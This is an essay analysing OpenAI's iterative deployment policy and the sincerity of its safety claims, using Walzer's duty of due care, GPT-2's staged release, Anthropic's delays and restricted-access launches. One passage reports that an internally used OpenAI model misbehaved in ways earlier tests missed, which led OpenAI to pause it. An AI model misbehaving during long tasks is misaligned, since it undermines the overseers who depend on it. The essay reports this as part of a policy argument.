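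Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its spread an "adaptation buffer". During this period people know what criminals will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Governments could stockpile protective equipment, for example, or help water companies and power stations improve their computer security. Much of this work doesn't involve AI. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already argued for more effort to adapt society, as well as to control what AI systems can do.

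Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay the wide release of a capability, or researchers can get better at predicting it so preparation starts earlier. OpenAI's releases can start the buffer sooner by showing everybody what AI can do, but they can also end it sooner by making competitors hurry to catch up. In the podcast interview, Toner estimated that the Chinese company DeepSeek had matched some American systems within a month or two, and others within six to nine months. A water company with old software would have little time to prepare. Toner expects a disaffected teenager to start using a new hacking tool well before thousands of infrastructure operators have protected themselves against it.

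A buffer also helps only if somebody uses it. As an example of how to use it, Toner mentioned screening orders for synthetic DNA, similar to rules in Biden's executive order, which Trump had already revoked. She admits that even a well-used buffer may be too short if AI advances very fast. Her argument covers only the misuse of AI by people. She is much less confident that society can adapt to machines more capable than we are, because we have no experience with them.

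Toner told the podcast that iterative deployment was a good approach as long as a developer was confident that a release would have no severe and irreversible consequences. ChatGPT met this condition if we count only its effects on users. But a race between large companies is hard to reverse, and its consequences are severe if it leads to unsafe AGI. OpenAI could at least have decided in advance what signs of a race would make it change its plans, instead of saying that it would do so "at some point".

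### A world in which OpenAI held ChatGPT back

Nobody can observe what would have happened if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. United Nations University argues that keeping such systems from the public would not have been feasible, because companies were under pressure to compete and others were giving their models away. But its examples of free models, Meta's LLaMA and those of Mistral, came out after ChatGPT, and ChatGPT partly caused the competition it describes. This evidence therefore can't show that the same competition and free models would have emerged without ChatGPT's release.

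The Council's text of December 2022, the closest evidence we have of what would have happened without ChatGPT, suggests that Europe would still have had some rules for general-purpose AI, though probably weaker ones. The comparison is rough, because GPT-4, other companies' models and a year of political bargaining all came between that text and the final Act. No comparable evidence exists for the United States, or for ChatGPT's effect on how soon AGI will arrive.

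We can't know what would have happened if OpenAI had waited, but the sooner another company would have released a popular chatbot, the smaller both the harm and the benefit of releasing ChatGPT early. Suppose Google would have released one six months after ChatGPT. Then ChatGPT started the race, and alerted governments and the public, only about six months early. So OpenAI can't fairly say that the race was bound to happen and also claim full credit for alerting them.

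The release of GPT-4 is harder to defend. When OpenAI released it, ChatGPT was fifteen weeks old, and Alexander had just written that nobody thought society had even partly adapted to ChatGPT. Legislators were already paying attention, so another release wasn't needed to alert them. It could show them how fast AI was improving, which was useful to know and which no single product could have shown. But they could have learned that in September almost as well as in March, and OpenAI's own forecasters had told it that waiting would mean less acceleration.

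## Whether there were less harmful ways to release

OpenAI's defence requires that no less harmful way of releasing its systems would have achieved the same good. This is probably its hardest premise to defend. OpenAI took real precautions with GPT-4, but it could have opened ChatGPT to fewer people at first and held GPT-4 back beyond March 2023, for example until September, without losing much of the good it says it wanted.

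### Walzer's soldier

In a French village during the First World War, a British soldier called Frank Richards had to clear cellars where German troops might be hiding. The safest method was to throw a bomb in and look around afterwards. Because some of the cellars held civilians, Richards and another man shouted down first. At one cellar they shouted twice, heard nothing, and were about to pull the pins when a young woman came up the steps. Her family had been too frightened to answer.

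Walzer (1977) uses this story in *Just and Unjust Wars* to show that the traditional doctrine of double effect is too lenient, because it would have let Richards bomb the cellars without shouting a warning. His job was legitimate, civilian deaths would not have served his aims, and over many cellars the gain to his side might have outweighed those deaths. By shouting, Richards accepted the risk that any Germans below would come out firing, but Walzer thinks he did only what we expect of soldiers.

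Under Walzer's duty of due care, someone who foresees a harm must try to reduce it, "accepting costs to himself". This duty is separate from proportionality, so even if ChatGPT's expected benefits justified the risk of a race, OpenAI would still have had to look for a less harmful way to release it.

Walzer thinks soldiers must accept risk to spare civilians, but only up to roughly the point where more risk would almost certainly doom the operation or make its losses too heavy for it to be repeated. In 1943 the Allies wanted to destroy a plant at Vemork, in occupied Norway, that made heavy water for Germany's atomic bomb project. British and Norwegian officials sent commandos instead of bombers because commandos were less likely to harm civilians. Thirty-four men died in the first attempt, and a second succeeded without casualties. The Germans later resumed production and tightened security,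 and American aircraft then bombed the plant, killing twenty-two civilians. Walzer thinks double effect could justify the air raid by that stage, but not as a first resort.

The law of war contains a similar duty in the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes appeared in the same year as Walzer's book. Besides the customary duties of care and warning, the protocol requires attackers to take all feasible precautions in choosing their weapons and methods. If several targets offer a similar military advantage, attackers must choose the one that endangers civilians least. Walzer addresses how much danger soldiers must accept to meet these duties, which the protocol does not specify.

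He also gives a peacetime example, in which a gas company is working on the pipes under his street. He has a right to strict safety standards, but the company may relax them if a neighbouring street is about to explode.

### The same test for a launch

With a gentler release, OpenAI would have lost money, feedback from users and perhaps some of its lead. Asking someone to accept these losses is easier to justify than asking them to risk being shot, but Walzer's limit seems fair here too. If OpenAI had to remain a leading developer to do any good, it did not have to choose a release that would have ruined it. An alternative therefore counts against the company if it would have slowed the race appreciably, kept most of the protective benefit, and left OpenAI with losses it could bear.

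Many ordinary precautions fail this test because they have nothing to do with rivals. A filter that stops a chatbot from explaining how to make a bomb protects the public, but it doesn't reduce the competitive pressure on Google. A release can also provide one protective benefit without another. For example, a company may learn a lot about a system's faults from a few hundred testers while the public learns nothing.

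### GPT-2 and its nine months

OpenAI had once released a model much more cautiously. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, which could write several coherent paragraphs, but published only the smallest of four versions. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that people might use the full model to produce deceptive or abusive text at scale. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August, and in November it released the full model, which was about twelve times the size of the smallest.

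During the nine-month delay, OpenAI gave four research groups access to the larger versions of GPT-2, and one of them studied how terrorists might use the model. OpenAI also published samples of the model's writing so that others could learn to detect it, and watched online forums, where it found people discussing misuse but little sign that they were attempting it. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) hoped that the delay had also given the public time to get used to trusting what they read a little less. In 2019 this aim of protecting the public was a reason to go slowly, and OpenAI later gave the same aim for iterative deployment.

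In 2025 OpenAI described its handling of GPT-2 as "outsized caution" that made sense only if AGI would arrive in a sudden jump. Miles Brundage, who had helped to plan the release and later led the company's policy research, publicly objected that none of the caution had depended on a sudden jump (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one, which was iterative deployment before the company used the name. He feared that OpenAI was now treating concerns as alarmist and would "just keep shipping" unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

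The documents from 2019 support Brundage. The risks they raise are fake news, impersonation and spam, which are reasons for caution however AGI arrives. That caution wasn't excessive even though, as OpenAI can point out, little misuse followed. A soldier who shouts a warning into a cellar isn't too careful just because the cellar turns out to be empty. If Walzer is right, Brundage is also right about the burden of proof, because Richards had a duty to shout even without evidence that a family was in the cellar.

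It is less clear that staging would have prevented a race. Students at Brown University published a model similar to GPT-2 before OpenAI had finished releasing its own, partly to show that they could. By November, other developers had released larger models. OpenAI kept to its plan anyway, to give the field an example of a complete staged release.

Google already knew how to build a chatbot, but ChatGPT alarmed it that winter by showing how much people wanted one. Although a staged release cannot stop competent rivals from copying a model, it can keep a hundred million people from trying it within two months. Staging might therefore have done more good with ChatGPT than it did with GPT-2.

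OpenAI could reply that ChatGPT was a late stage. It had given developers and researchers access to its language models since June 2020, and the models behind ChatGPT had been available to developers for almost a year. That deserves some credit, but Robert Trager, an AI governance expert at Oxford, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases often and changes little each time. The model changed little between the developers' version and ChatGPT, but the audience grew from software developers to anybody with an internet connection.

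### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded, trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, according to its *Core views on AI safety* (2023). It began to offer Claude to the public only when other companies' products had nearly caught up. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later said he had feared starting an arms race. In Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*, he estimates that the world "gained a few months" and says that Anthropic lost the lead in consumer AI because of the delay.

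The best-known account of Anthropic's delay is *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, who was then on OpenAI's board. The paper is about costly signals, which are actions that make a promise believable because the actor gives something up to take them. It classes the delay as an "installment cost", one that a company bears over time, in this case through lost future revenue. It argues that Anthropic had shown that it wanted to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to provoke. The paper focuses on what such costs reveal about a company's motives, but whether the delay did any good matters more for judging due care.

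It may have done very little, partly because of OpenAI. According to *Anthropic vs. OpenAI* (2026), a Reuters story published by Daily Sabah, OpenAI had considered launching a chat assistant with GPT-4 in March 2023. But in mid-November 2022 Altman heard rumours of Anthropic's chatbot and told staff to get one ready as quickly as possible. OpenAI released ChatGPT about two weeks later. The sources are anonymous and were recalling events from more than three years earlier, though four people gave Reuters this account.

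If they are right, OpenAI's defense that it didn't expect so many users is weaker than it looked. Its employees may honestly have expected few, but its chief executive was already trying to beat a competitor. Two weeks also left little time to look for a less harmful way to launch. And OpenAI can't argue from Anthropic's experience that holding back is useless, because OpenAI's own release made it useless.

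Altman had a reason to hurry, because if Anthropic was about to launch, waiting would only have let someone else start the race. But he was acting on a misleading rumour, since Anthropic was holding its chatbot back, as Google was. He could perhaps have asked Anthropic about its plans. Competitors who agree to wait for each other may break antitrust law, though a company that waits on its own has made no such agreement. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four consumers are suing OpenAI, Anthropic and two other companies for allegedly agreeing to slow AI down, and that their complaint relies on the companies' public statements.

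Copying Anthropic would not have suited OpenAI's purpose, though, because people outside Anthropic learned little from a chatbot they couldn't use. If every developer waited for another to go first, as Anthropic did, the public would never get to try anything and, in OpenAI's view, would be unprepared when AGI arrived. OpenAI could reasonably say that someone had to go first, but that doesn't mean the first release had to be free, open to everyone and ready in two weeks.

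### Waiting between releases

Alexander's idea fits OpenAI's aims better. The developer would release a new system only after society had adapted to the last one and safety researchers had learned all they could from it. Taken literally, the second condition would rule out another release for a very long time, because researchers could probably still learn something from GPT-2. A practical version would set an interval between releases, or list what had to happen before the next one. However, *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that staged releases have no standard time frame, and that serious research on social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years.

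OpenAI waited fifteen weeks between ChatGPT and GPT-4, slightly longer than it had waited between GPT-2's stages. But those stages were different sizes of one model, they reached a small audience, and no rival declared an emergency. GPT-4 was much better than the model behind ChatGPT, and it came out while schools and legislators were still working out what to do about ChatGPT.

OpenAI deserves more credit for the six months of safety work before GPT-4's launch. A company that cared only about winning would have launched sooner. OpenAI accepted the disadvantage of holding back a finished model while competitors worked on theirs, partly to avoid speeding up the race.

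The forecasters had told OpenAI that delaying GPT-4 by six more months would reduce acceleration, and OpenAI could probably have waited that long. ChatGPT was already the most popular chatbot in the world, so OpenAI would have lost revenue and some of its technical lead but was unlikely to collapse. People would have learned about GPT-4 a little later and had more time to get used to its predecessor. If six months seemed too long for an uncertain gain, OpenAI could have waited three and asked the forecasters again.

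Delaying OpenAI's own release of GPT-4 would have achieved less unless Microsoft had delayed too. Alexander guessed that OpenAI had given Microsoft a rough draft of GPT-4 for the new Bing, and he was right that the model was GPT-4. Rivals could therefore study an early version from February, though only because OpenAI had let Microsoft use the model.

OpenAI published its discussion of acceleration risk on the day it released GPT-4, which left people no time to act on the warning before the release. It could have published the same discussion a few months earlier with almost no downside, though an early announcement might have alerted competitors as well as governments.

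### Access for selected users

By 2026, developers were sometimes limiting a powerful model to chosen users. On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding weaknesses in software that the company thought a general release would be irresponsible. According to *The Deferral Trap*, Anthropic still published a 244-page system card for the model. The Next Web reported that the company gave access to roughly fifty vetted partners, who could repair their systems before attackers had anything similar.

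OpenAI followed in June by first offering its GPT-5.6 models only to "a small group of trusted partners". Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) adds that OpenAI reportedly did so at the American government's request. A limited release has an advantage over delay alone because somebody is using the extra time to prepare.

Private access doesn't teach the public, as OpenAI could reply, but officials can learn a good deal without a public release. They took Mythos seriously even though hardly anyone could use it. The EU negotiated for weeks to get access, and on 2 June the White House asked companies to submit models for testing thirty days before general release.

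In 2022, officials might not have believed a warning about an unreleased model. When OpenAI held back GPT-2, many researchers thought its fears were exaggerated, and some suspected a publicity stunt. By 2026, officials had more than three years' experience of chatbots, which made such a warning easier to believe. This is a good argument for having released something like ChatGPT once, but a much weaker one for releasing GPT-4, which came out when people were already paying attention.

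Developers can also learn from using a model internally before they release it to the public. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that a limited group inside the company used for long tasks. The model failed in ways that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and safeguards, and then restored access to a limited group. The company said this reinforced the value of iterative deployment, so by its own account it can get some of the policy's benefits before releasing a model to customers.

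A more serious objection is that restricted access concentrates power. According to index.vn, Altman accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" over Mythos in April 2026 and complained that some people had long wanted to keep AI in the hands of a smaller group. OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 two months later, but his complaint about access was fair. On 12 June the American government barred all foreigners from Anthropic's newest models, including people defending allied countries' computers. Anthropic shut the models off for everyone the next day, and the EU lost the access it had just been offered. Two weeks later the government let a select group of American organisations regain access. According to CSET's *How did the government decide OpenAI’s frontier model was safe to release?* (2026), the way officials evaluate and approve such models also lacks transparency.

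Someone other than the developer or the government could choose the users. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggested a neutral "staged release board" to decide who gets early access. Auditors would then have less reason to fear losing their access over an unflattering report. OpenAI could have tried this on a small scale in 2022. In any case, the worry about power is much greater for a model that can break into computers, and that outsiders may never get to use, than for a chatbot that everyone gets a few months late.

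Limited access may also do little to slow a race. Chatham House points out that restricting a model just before release does not slow frontier development. Rivals who hear that a model is too dangerous to sell may try harder to build something similar.

OpenAI could fairly add that it did not have the release methods of 2026 when it launched ChatGPT. Walzer says that the risk soldiers may impose depends partly on the technology available. No government had an established way to vet a chatbot in 2022. It was also less obvious who should get ChatGPT first, because it had not found thousands of software flaws for chosen partners to repair. But OpenAI had shared GPT-2 with selected partners in 2019, and Google opened Bard to trusted testers only ten weeks after ChatGPT's launch.

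The simplest precaution, which required no new method, was to limit the number of people who could sign up. A cap of 100,000, the highest guess in the employees' betting pool, would have allowed for as many users as OpenAI was counting on. When a million people turned up within five days, OpenAI could have paused to consider how its competitors would react. A waiting list might also have attracted publicity, as holding back GPT-2 did, and Google would have noticed eventually. But 100,000 users could have found plenty of harmful answers, and OpenAI could have made sure that those users included teachers, journalists and officials. If it had then doubled the cap every month, ChatGPT would have reached 100 million users in about ten months instead of two.

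## How to tell whether the protective intention was sincere

When a company skips an easy precaution, such as a cap on sign-ups, people may reasonably suspect that it never cared much about protecting anyone. If OpenAI never did, it can't defend itself by appealing to double effect or mitigation. OpenAI probably did want to give people time to prepare, but it also wanted several other things. Its wish to give people time seems to have influenced the release of GPT-4 more than the release of ChatGPT, and it seldom stopped OpenAI from doing something it badly wanted to do.

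### Lying, rationalizing and mixed motives

A person is sincere about an intention if she has the aim she professes and it is one of her reasons for acting. Suppose a father who loves surfing tells his children that they are going to the seaside because the air is good for them. If he thinks sea air does nothing for children, he is lying. If he believes the air is good for them, but would find another health reason to go as soon as a doctor told him it was useless, he is rationalizing. If he cares about both the children's health and the surfing, and would take the family to the mountains on the doctor's advice, even reluctantly, his motives are mixed.

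Asking OpenAI's leaders whether they were sincere won't help much, because people who are rationalizing believe what they say. Better evidence would be whether OpenAI stated its protective aim before it released its systems, whether it would have withheld them if it had thought that would protect people better, and whether it gave up anything for the sake of that aim.

None of these tests is conclusive on its own. People often have aims they never announce, and they can sacrifice a lot for the sake of their reputation. But a reason someone thought of afterwards will usually fail the first test, and a rationalization will usually fail the second.

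### How a company can have an intention

OpenAI is an organization whose employees had different reasons for what they did. The American philosopher Peter French argued in "The Corporation as a Moral Person" (1979) that a company can still have intentions of its own, because it has lines of authority that settle who decides what and rules for recognizing which decisions are the company's. In his view, if managers make a decision through these procedures and in line with established policy, the company acts for the policy's reasons, even if some managers agreed for personal reasons, such as pleasing a boss.

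In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit hold that a group is an agent if it forms beliefs and aims and acts on them fairly consistently. They also explain why we can't always work out what a group thinks by counting its members' views. Suppose three executives agree to release a chatbot only if the public would learn from it and rivals would stay calm.

| | Would the public learn? | Would rivals stay calm? | Release it? |
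|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cara | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If they vote on the two reasons and follow the result, the company will release a chatbot that most of them would have held back, even though only Ann accepts both reasons for releasing it.

On French's account, iterative deployment was one of OpenAI's reasons for releasing ChatGPT, because it was company policy and OpenAI cited it in the launch announcement. This seems slightly too generous. People can cite a policy to justify a decision they have already made, and Altman reportedly hurried the launch because he feared that a rival would go first. List and Pettit's account is more demanding because the aim must fit what the company does over the years.

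On either account, one employee's sincerity doesn't settle whether the company's intention was sincere. Jan Leike, who helped to make ChatGPT, left OpenAI in May 2024 and complained publicly that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". When people like him leave, a company can keep the wording of a policy but gradually lose the aim behind it.

### What OpenAI had said before ChatGPT

Almost nine months before the launch, Leike, Miles Brundage, Sandhini Agarwal and five colleagues explained why releasing models was good for safety in OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022). They had expected people to misuse GPT-3 mainly for political disinformation, but they caught hundreds of people trying to misuse it, often in ways they had not expected to be common, such as advertising dubious medical products and acting out racist fantasies. They had also limited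 the length of the model's answers to make propaganda harder to write, but a trial showed that the limit had little effect on rule violations.

OpenAI already had evidence that releases teach useful lessons, so it did not invent the idea to excuse ChatGPT. But this post mostly describes lessons for the company itself. It does recommend first-hand experience of AI to others as "invaluable", which comes close to the later argument, but as advice to readers who wanted to get involved, not as a plan to prepare the public.

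OpenAI also listed "starting with a small user base" among its methods, and mentioned private trials and limits on use. By then it had ended its waiting list for developers because it felt better able to catch misuse. Opening ChatGPT to everyone was perhaps the next step, but it was a very large one, and OpenAI had just recommended small steps.

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it again said it was doing so to learn from users, and it offered prizes of up to $500 in credits for useful feedback. It did not mention giving society time to adapt or governments time to regulate.

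Altman added that reason in January 2023, when schools were already worrying about cheating. According to the *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, he told the journalist Connie Loizos that the responsible course was to let people, institutions and policymakers get used to AI very gradually. He said it was better to release a "very weak and imperfect system" now than to surprise everybody in a few years. He also had a more ordinary reason for building ChatGPT, which was that he had long believed people wanted to talk to these models. He had kept urging other developers to build something like that, but nobody quite did, so OpenAI built it.

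OpenAI didn't say that releasing ChatGPT would help prepare society for AGI until the product had become famous. That timing doesn't quite justify cynicism, because OpenAI had already hoped in 2019 that its slow release of GPT-2 would help the public get used to machine-written text. OpenAI may also have left this reason out at the launch because it expected at most 100,000 people to try the demo, too few to prepare society for AGI.

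Under this explanation, OpenAI was honest, but its defence is weaker. If the company didn't expect ChatGPT to reach the public on a large scale, it can hardly have released it to prepare the public. OpenAI was probably sincere about wanting feedback, which is a respectable but more modest aim. GPT-4 is different because, by the time OpenAI released it in March 2023, Altman had stated the protective aim in an interview and the company had published it in *Planning for AGI and beyond*.

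### Soares and the draft

It is harder to tell whether the protective aim would have changed OpenAI's plans, because the same choices usually served both safety and profit. According to OpenAI, its researchers made InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT trained to follow instructions, to study long-term safety problems, and customers then overwhelmingly preferred it to the original GPT-3. The company admitted that safety and profit would not always coincide, because more powerful systems would often take longer to make safe and OpenAI would then miss chances to make money.

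A race is the clearest case in which the two motives should lead to different actions. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI promised to change its plans significantly if dangers such as an unsafe race came to outweigh the benefits of its releases. Nate Soares read this promise in a draft that Altman sent him, and told Altman it was too vague to understand. Soares's comparison of the draft with the published version shows that Altman added that these were plans "around continuous deployment". This made the promise clearer but also narrower, since OpenAI could now keep it by changing how it released its models without slowing their development.

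Altman made several other changes in the direction Soares wanted. He had written that releasing weaker systems would "avoid" situations in which the world gets only one chance, and he changed "avoid" to "minimize." Soares had complained that AI capabilities were far ahead of safety research, and Altman added a sentence about the importance of improving the ratio between the two. He also cut a phrase about how much OpenAI would learn from its releases, so the sentence now mentions only what society would gain. Soares's overall impression was that Altman had changed the wording to accommodate other people's views but had not changed his mind on the important disagreements.

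Soares called the policy a rationalization for continuing the "fun/cool work" of making AI more capable, though he wasn't accusing Altman of lying. He welcomed the promise to act as if the risks were existential, and praised the cap on investors' profits and the clause in OpenAI's Charter about helping a rival instead of racing it. But he doubted that the company's culture had absorbed any of this, and wrote that only actions mattered in the end.

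The charge by itself has rather thin support. Soares thought the argument was bad and the work was fun, but people often sincerely believe bad arguments for things they enjoy. A better reason for suspicion is that almost any outcome of a release would seem to confirm the policy, since a smooth release can be taken to show that society is adapting and a bad one that it has learned a lesson while the stakes are low. People who would give the same reason for acting after either result should wonder whether it is their real motive.

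### A promise about the future

Alexander raised a similar worry in his review of OpenAI's post. He asked readers to imagine the oil company ExxonMobil announcing that it has consulted the leading environmentalists and will do everything they ask once climate change "starts to be a real threat". An environmentalist might be touched by this, then wonder why the threat is still in the future and what the company plans to do until then. ExxonMobil might be lying, or it might sincerely intend to stop pumping oil when the final proof arrives but never recognize that proof because it has an interest in pumping oil.

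Alexander found OpenAI more believable than his imaginary oil company. Each bit of warming does some harm, but a chatbot may be harmless even if a later system is deadly, so it can make sense to hurry at first and be very careful later. He wanted OpenAI to say what would make it change. Its Charter gave a "better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical condition for helping a rival build AGI, but did not specify who would judge the chances or which rivals would qualify. Alexander compared a firmer version of this commitment to a legally binding promise from ExxonMobil to change when warming passed 1.5°C. He set himself a reminder to check in March 2024 whether anything had come of it.

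OpenAI released GPT-4 eighteen days after it published the promise, despite its own forecast about acceleration. Perhaps Altman did not yet see the rivalry as a danger. In the January interview he said competition was good "at least until we get to AGI", and that he hoped AI would become a cheap commodity. He also predicted that OpenAI would "sit on" its technology for much longer than people would like, and it had in fact already kept GPT-4 unreleased for about five months.

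As competition grew, OpenAI changed its plans to release models more often. Altman told an audience at Stanford, in STVP's *Responsible AI Deployment* (2024), that more capable models would have to come out "even more iteratively", in smaller steps than one major update every couple of years. He admitted that it was not obvious how to do this. Smaller steps are probably easier to adapt to, but a company would also choose them if it wanted something new to announce whenever a rival did, so this change is weak evidence of OpenAI's motives.

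The promise seems to have influenced OpenAI more when the danger came from a model itself. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that if a model's risks became unacceptable, it might test the model in secure settings, limit it to trusted users, or release tools the AI had developed rather than the AI itself. It later did some of this when it paused a model that had misbehaved inside the company and first offered GPT-5.6 to selected partners, though the latter was reportedly at the government's request. But there is little sign that fear of a race ever held back a launch, apart from the months of work on GPT-4, for which concern about acceleration was one of several reasons.

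### What OpenAI gave up

A company can make its good intentions more believable by giving something up or putting something at risk for them. The CSET paper that praised Anthropic's delay describes several ways to do this besides losing revenue over time. A company can make a public commitment that it would suffer for breaking. It can spend money up front that it won't get back, for example on facilities for testing AI. Or it can invest in something that may partly pay for itself later, such as research that makes its models easier to understand.

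OpenAI made a sacrifice by spending months testing and improving GPT-4 before releasing it. The company presumably made up for some of this, because customers like a model that behaves well, but it could not have known how close its competitors were.

Public commitments are weaker evidence, since they constrain a company only if somebody can tell when it breaks them. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) examined the promises that OpenAI and fifteen other companies made to the American government. Except for a promise to report publicly on their systems, the commitments gave the public no way to check what the companies had done. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) suggests paying attention to what developers reveal about themselves in their ordinary business, and OpenAI's ordinary business reflects less well on it than its promises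 do.

One example is OpenAI's lobbying in Brussels, which mostly took place before ChatGPT's release. It became public in June 2023, when *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) reported on documents obtained from the European Commission. In September 2022, OpenAI sent officials a seven-page paper arguing that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. The company opposed an amendment that would have put strict duties on AI whose text or images people could mistake for human work. It also wanted exceptions for some uses in schools and hiring, such as drafting exam questions for a teacher to select. The European Parliament's text of June 2023 left out the amendment and included an exemption close to what OpenAI wanted.

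Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now, who read the paper for Perrigo, summed up its message as "trust us to self-regulate". He found it confusing that a company would ask politicians for regulation, boast about its safeguards, and then object when politicians proposed making such safeguards compulsory. OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for its views. Its spokesperson also said it had supported the later rules for foundation models, the large models behind products like ChatGPT, though these rules were lighter than the ones it had opposed.

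A company can oppose a particular rule and still want regulation. General-purpose models did fit badly into the law's original scheme, and OpenAI's request to be allowed to fix safety problems without waiting for a lengthy assessment was plainly sensible. But a company that wanted to give governments time to regulate might have proposed rules of its own. After a meeting in June 2022, a Commission official told Perrigo, "OpenAI did not tell us what good regulation should look like." OpenAI opposed regulation that would have applied to it soon, and later called for regulation that would mostly have applied to future systems. In November 2025 it still held that almost all uses of current AI should face minimal new rules.

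Altman's plans for chips are harder to reconcile with what he had written. In February 2023 OpenAI argued that AGI would be safer if it came before too much spare computing power had built up. About a year later, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that he was seeking up to $7 trillion to make more AI chips. Obsolete's *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy* doubts that he would raise anything like that much, but argues that even a small part of it would greatly increase the supply of chips, and with it the danger he had described. Altman had not said that he had changed his mind about that danger.

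In *Our principles*, Altman acknowledged that buying huge amounts of computing power on a relatively small revenue looked weird, and explained it by his belief in "universal prosperity". This is a good motive, but it differs from the protective one. The spending also makes caution more expensive. Schmitter (2025), in *OpenAI Declared Code Red. That's Everybody's Problem*, puts OpenAI's commitments to data centres at $1.4 trillion over eight years, or $175 billion a year on average, while CSET estimated its revenue in 2025 at about $13 billion. OpenAI has to keep growing to meet these commitments, and would have to justify to its creditors any pause it decided society needed.

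OpenAI had presented its structure as protection against such pressure. It wrote in February 2023 that it capped returns so that shareholders would not push it to deploy something catastrophic. Its nonprofit parent could override commercial interests and even cancel obligations to shareholders if safety required it. Altman had told Loizos that, because of the cap, the company had no incentive to "capture all of the infinite dollars".

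In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit, and removed the cap on investors' returns. The nonprofit kept the power to appoint the board and about a quarter of the shares, so part of the protection remained. But the cap was what had made the protection convincing, because it cost investors money.

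Two months later Google's Gemini 3 model beat OpenAI's on important tests, and Altman declared a "code red". Schmitter reports that he told employees to drop everything and improve ChatGPT, and that OpenAI released GPT-5.2 soon afterwards. She concludes that market position matters more to the company than safety. Her article is an opinion piece and gives no example of a test that OpenAI skipped, so it doesn't establish that standards fell. It does show that OpenAI treated falling behind a competitor as an emergency. Altman said on television that same month that he worried about whether people would have time to adapt (Fortune, 2025), but there were no reports of him declaring a code red over that concern.

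### The case that OpenAI meant it

OpenAI has given much the same account of its policy to very different audiences for more than three years, which is some evidence that the protective intention was sincere. A company that only needed an excuse for one launch wouldn't have had to keep repeating it. Altman told TIME in May 2023 that society could cope with gradual releases because people are "much smarter and savvier" than many experts think. In 2025 OpenAI listed giving society time to adapt as one of three purposes of iterative deployment, and in April 2026 Altman called the policy "one of the most important things we've figured out".

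OpenAI grew more dismissive of its old caution, while its central claim, that society adapts best to AI in steps, stayed the same. Zvi's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* preserves an earlier wording of the 2025 statement, in which OpenAI described its caution over GPT-2 as "disproportionate" to the model's apparent power. The company later changed this to "outsized". By 2026 Altman was calling the original fear about GPT-2 "misplaced", though he credited it with leading OpenAI to its policy.

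Repeating a claim is easy, and people can hold on to a rationalization all their lives, so what OpenAI volunteered against its own interest is better evidence. On the day it chose not to wait, it published its forecasters' finding that waiting would have reduced acceleration. Altman also showed the draft of *Planning for AGI and beyond* to people likely to object, including Soares and, according to Obsolete, two board members who later voted to dismiss him.

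Alexander quotes a more cynical theory from the writer Brian Chau, that OpenAI warns about its products because danger makes them sound exciting. The theory could explain talk of superintelligence taking over the world, but it can hardly explain a dry passage about release dates, deep in a technical document, that mainly gave critics something to quote.

The 2026 statements go further than the earlier ones. In April, Altman wrote that OpenAI expected periods when it would have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious problems "before proceeding further". In June, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in *Built for broad benefit* (2026) an international organization that could slow the most advanced AI development when necessary. One reason they gave, a frank admission from a competitor, was that commercial and national competition is "hard to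 escape".

There are two reasons not to make too much of this. TechRadar's *'Entirely automating everything is not the future we want'* reported that the plan appeared on the day OpenAI filed confidentially to go public, and suggested that public relations was part of its purpose. A slowdown that binds everybody would also hurt OpenAI much less than one it undertook alone. In the same plan, Altman and Pachocki set a goal of automating much of OpenAI's research by March 2028, and they expected this automation to determine the pace of progress. They argued that people would need such systems to make AI safe, which may be true but is also the kind of argument that worried Soares.

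A sincere company in a race should want an agreement to slow down together if it believes that stopping alone would only hand the lead to someone else. Since its 2018 Charter, OpenAI has held the fairly coherent position that it would compete for now, and cooperate or stop when AGI was near. But the sacrifices always come later, so we can't tell from its record so far whether OpenAI will make them.

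### How much a mixed motive can support

OpenAI probably wanted to protect people, make money, beat its rivals and be the company that built AGI. The doctrine of double effect allows mixed motives. A surgeon who operates for the fee and the prestige as well as to save the patient still intends to save the patient, and earning a fee is not the same as intending harm. The good aim only has to be one of her real reasons. Protecting people was very likely one of OpenAI's real reasons with GPT-4. With ChatGPT, learning from users was one, but it is doubtful that preparing society was.

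A protective intention can be sincere without being strong. The father at the seaside may truly care about his children's health and still keep surfing when one of them starts to cough. OpenAI's concern for society led it to fund months of testing and publish some unusually candid writing, but was too weak to make it hold GPT-4 back until September or preserve the cap on profits. Concern of this strength can explain why a company took precautions that required manageable sacrifices, but it gives the public little assurance that the company will take precautions that require larger ones.

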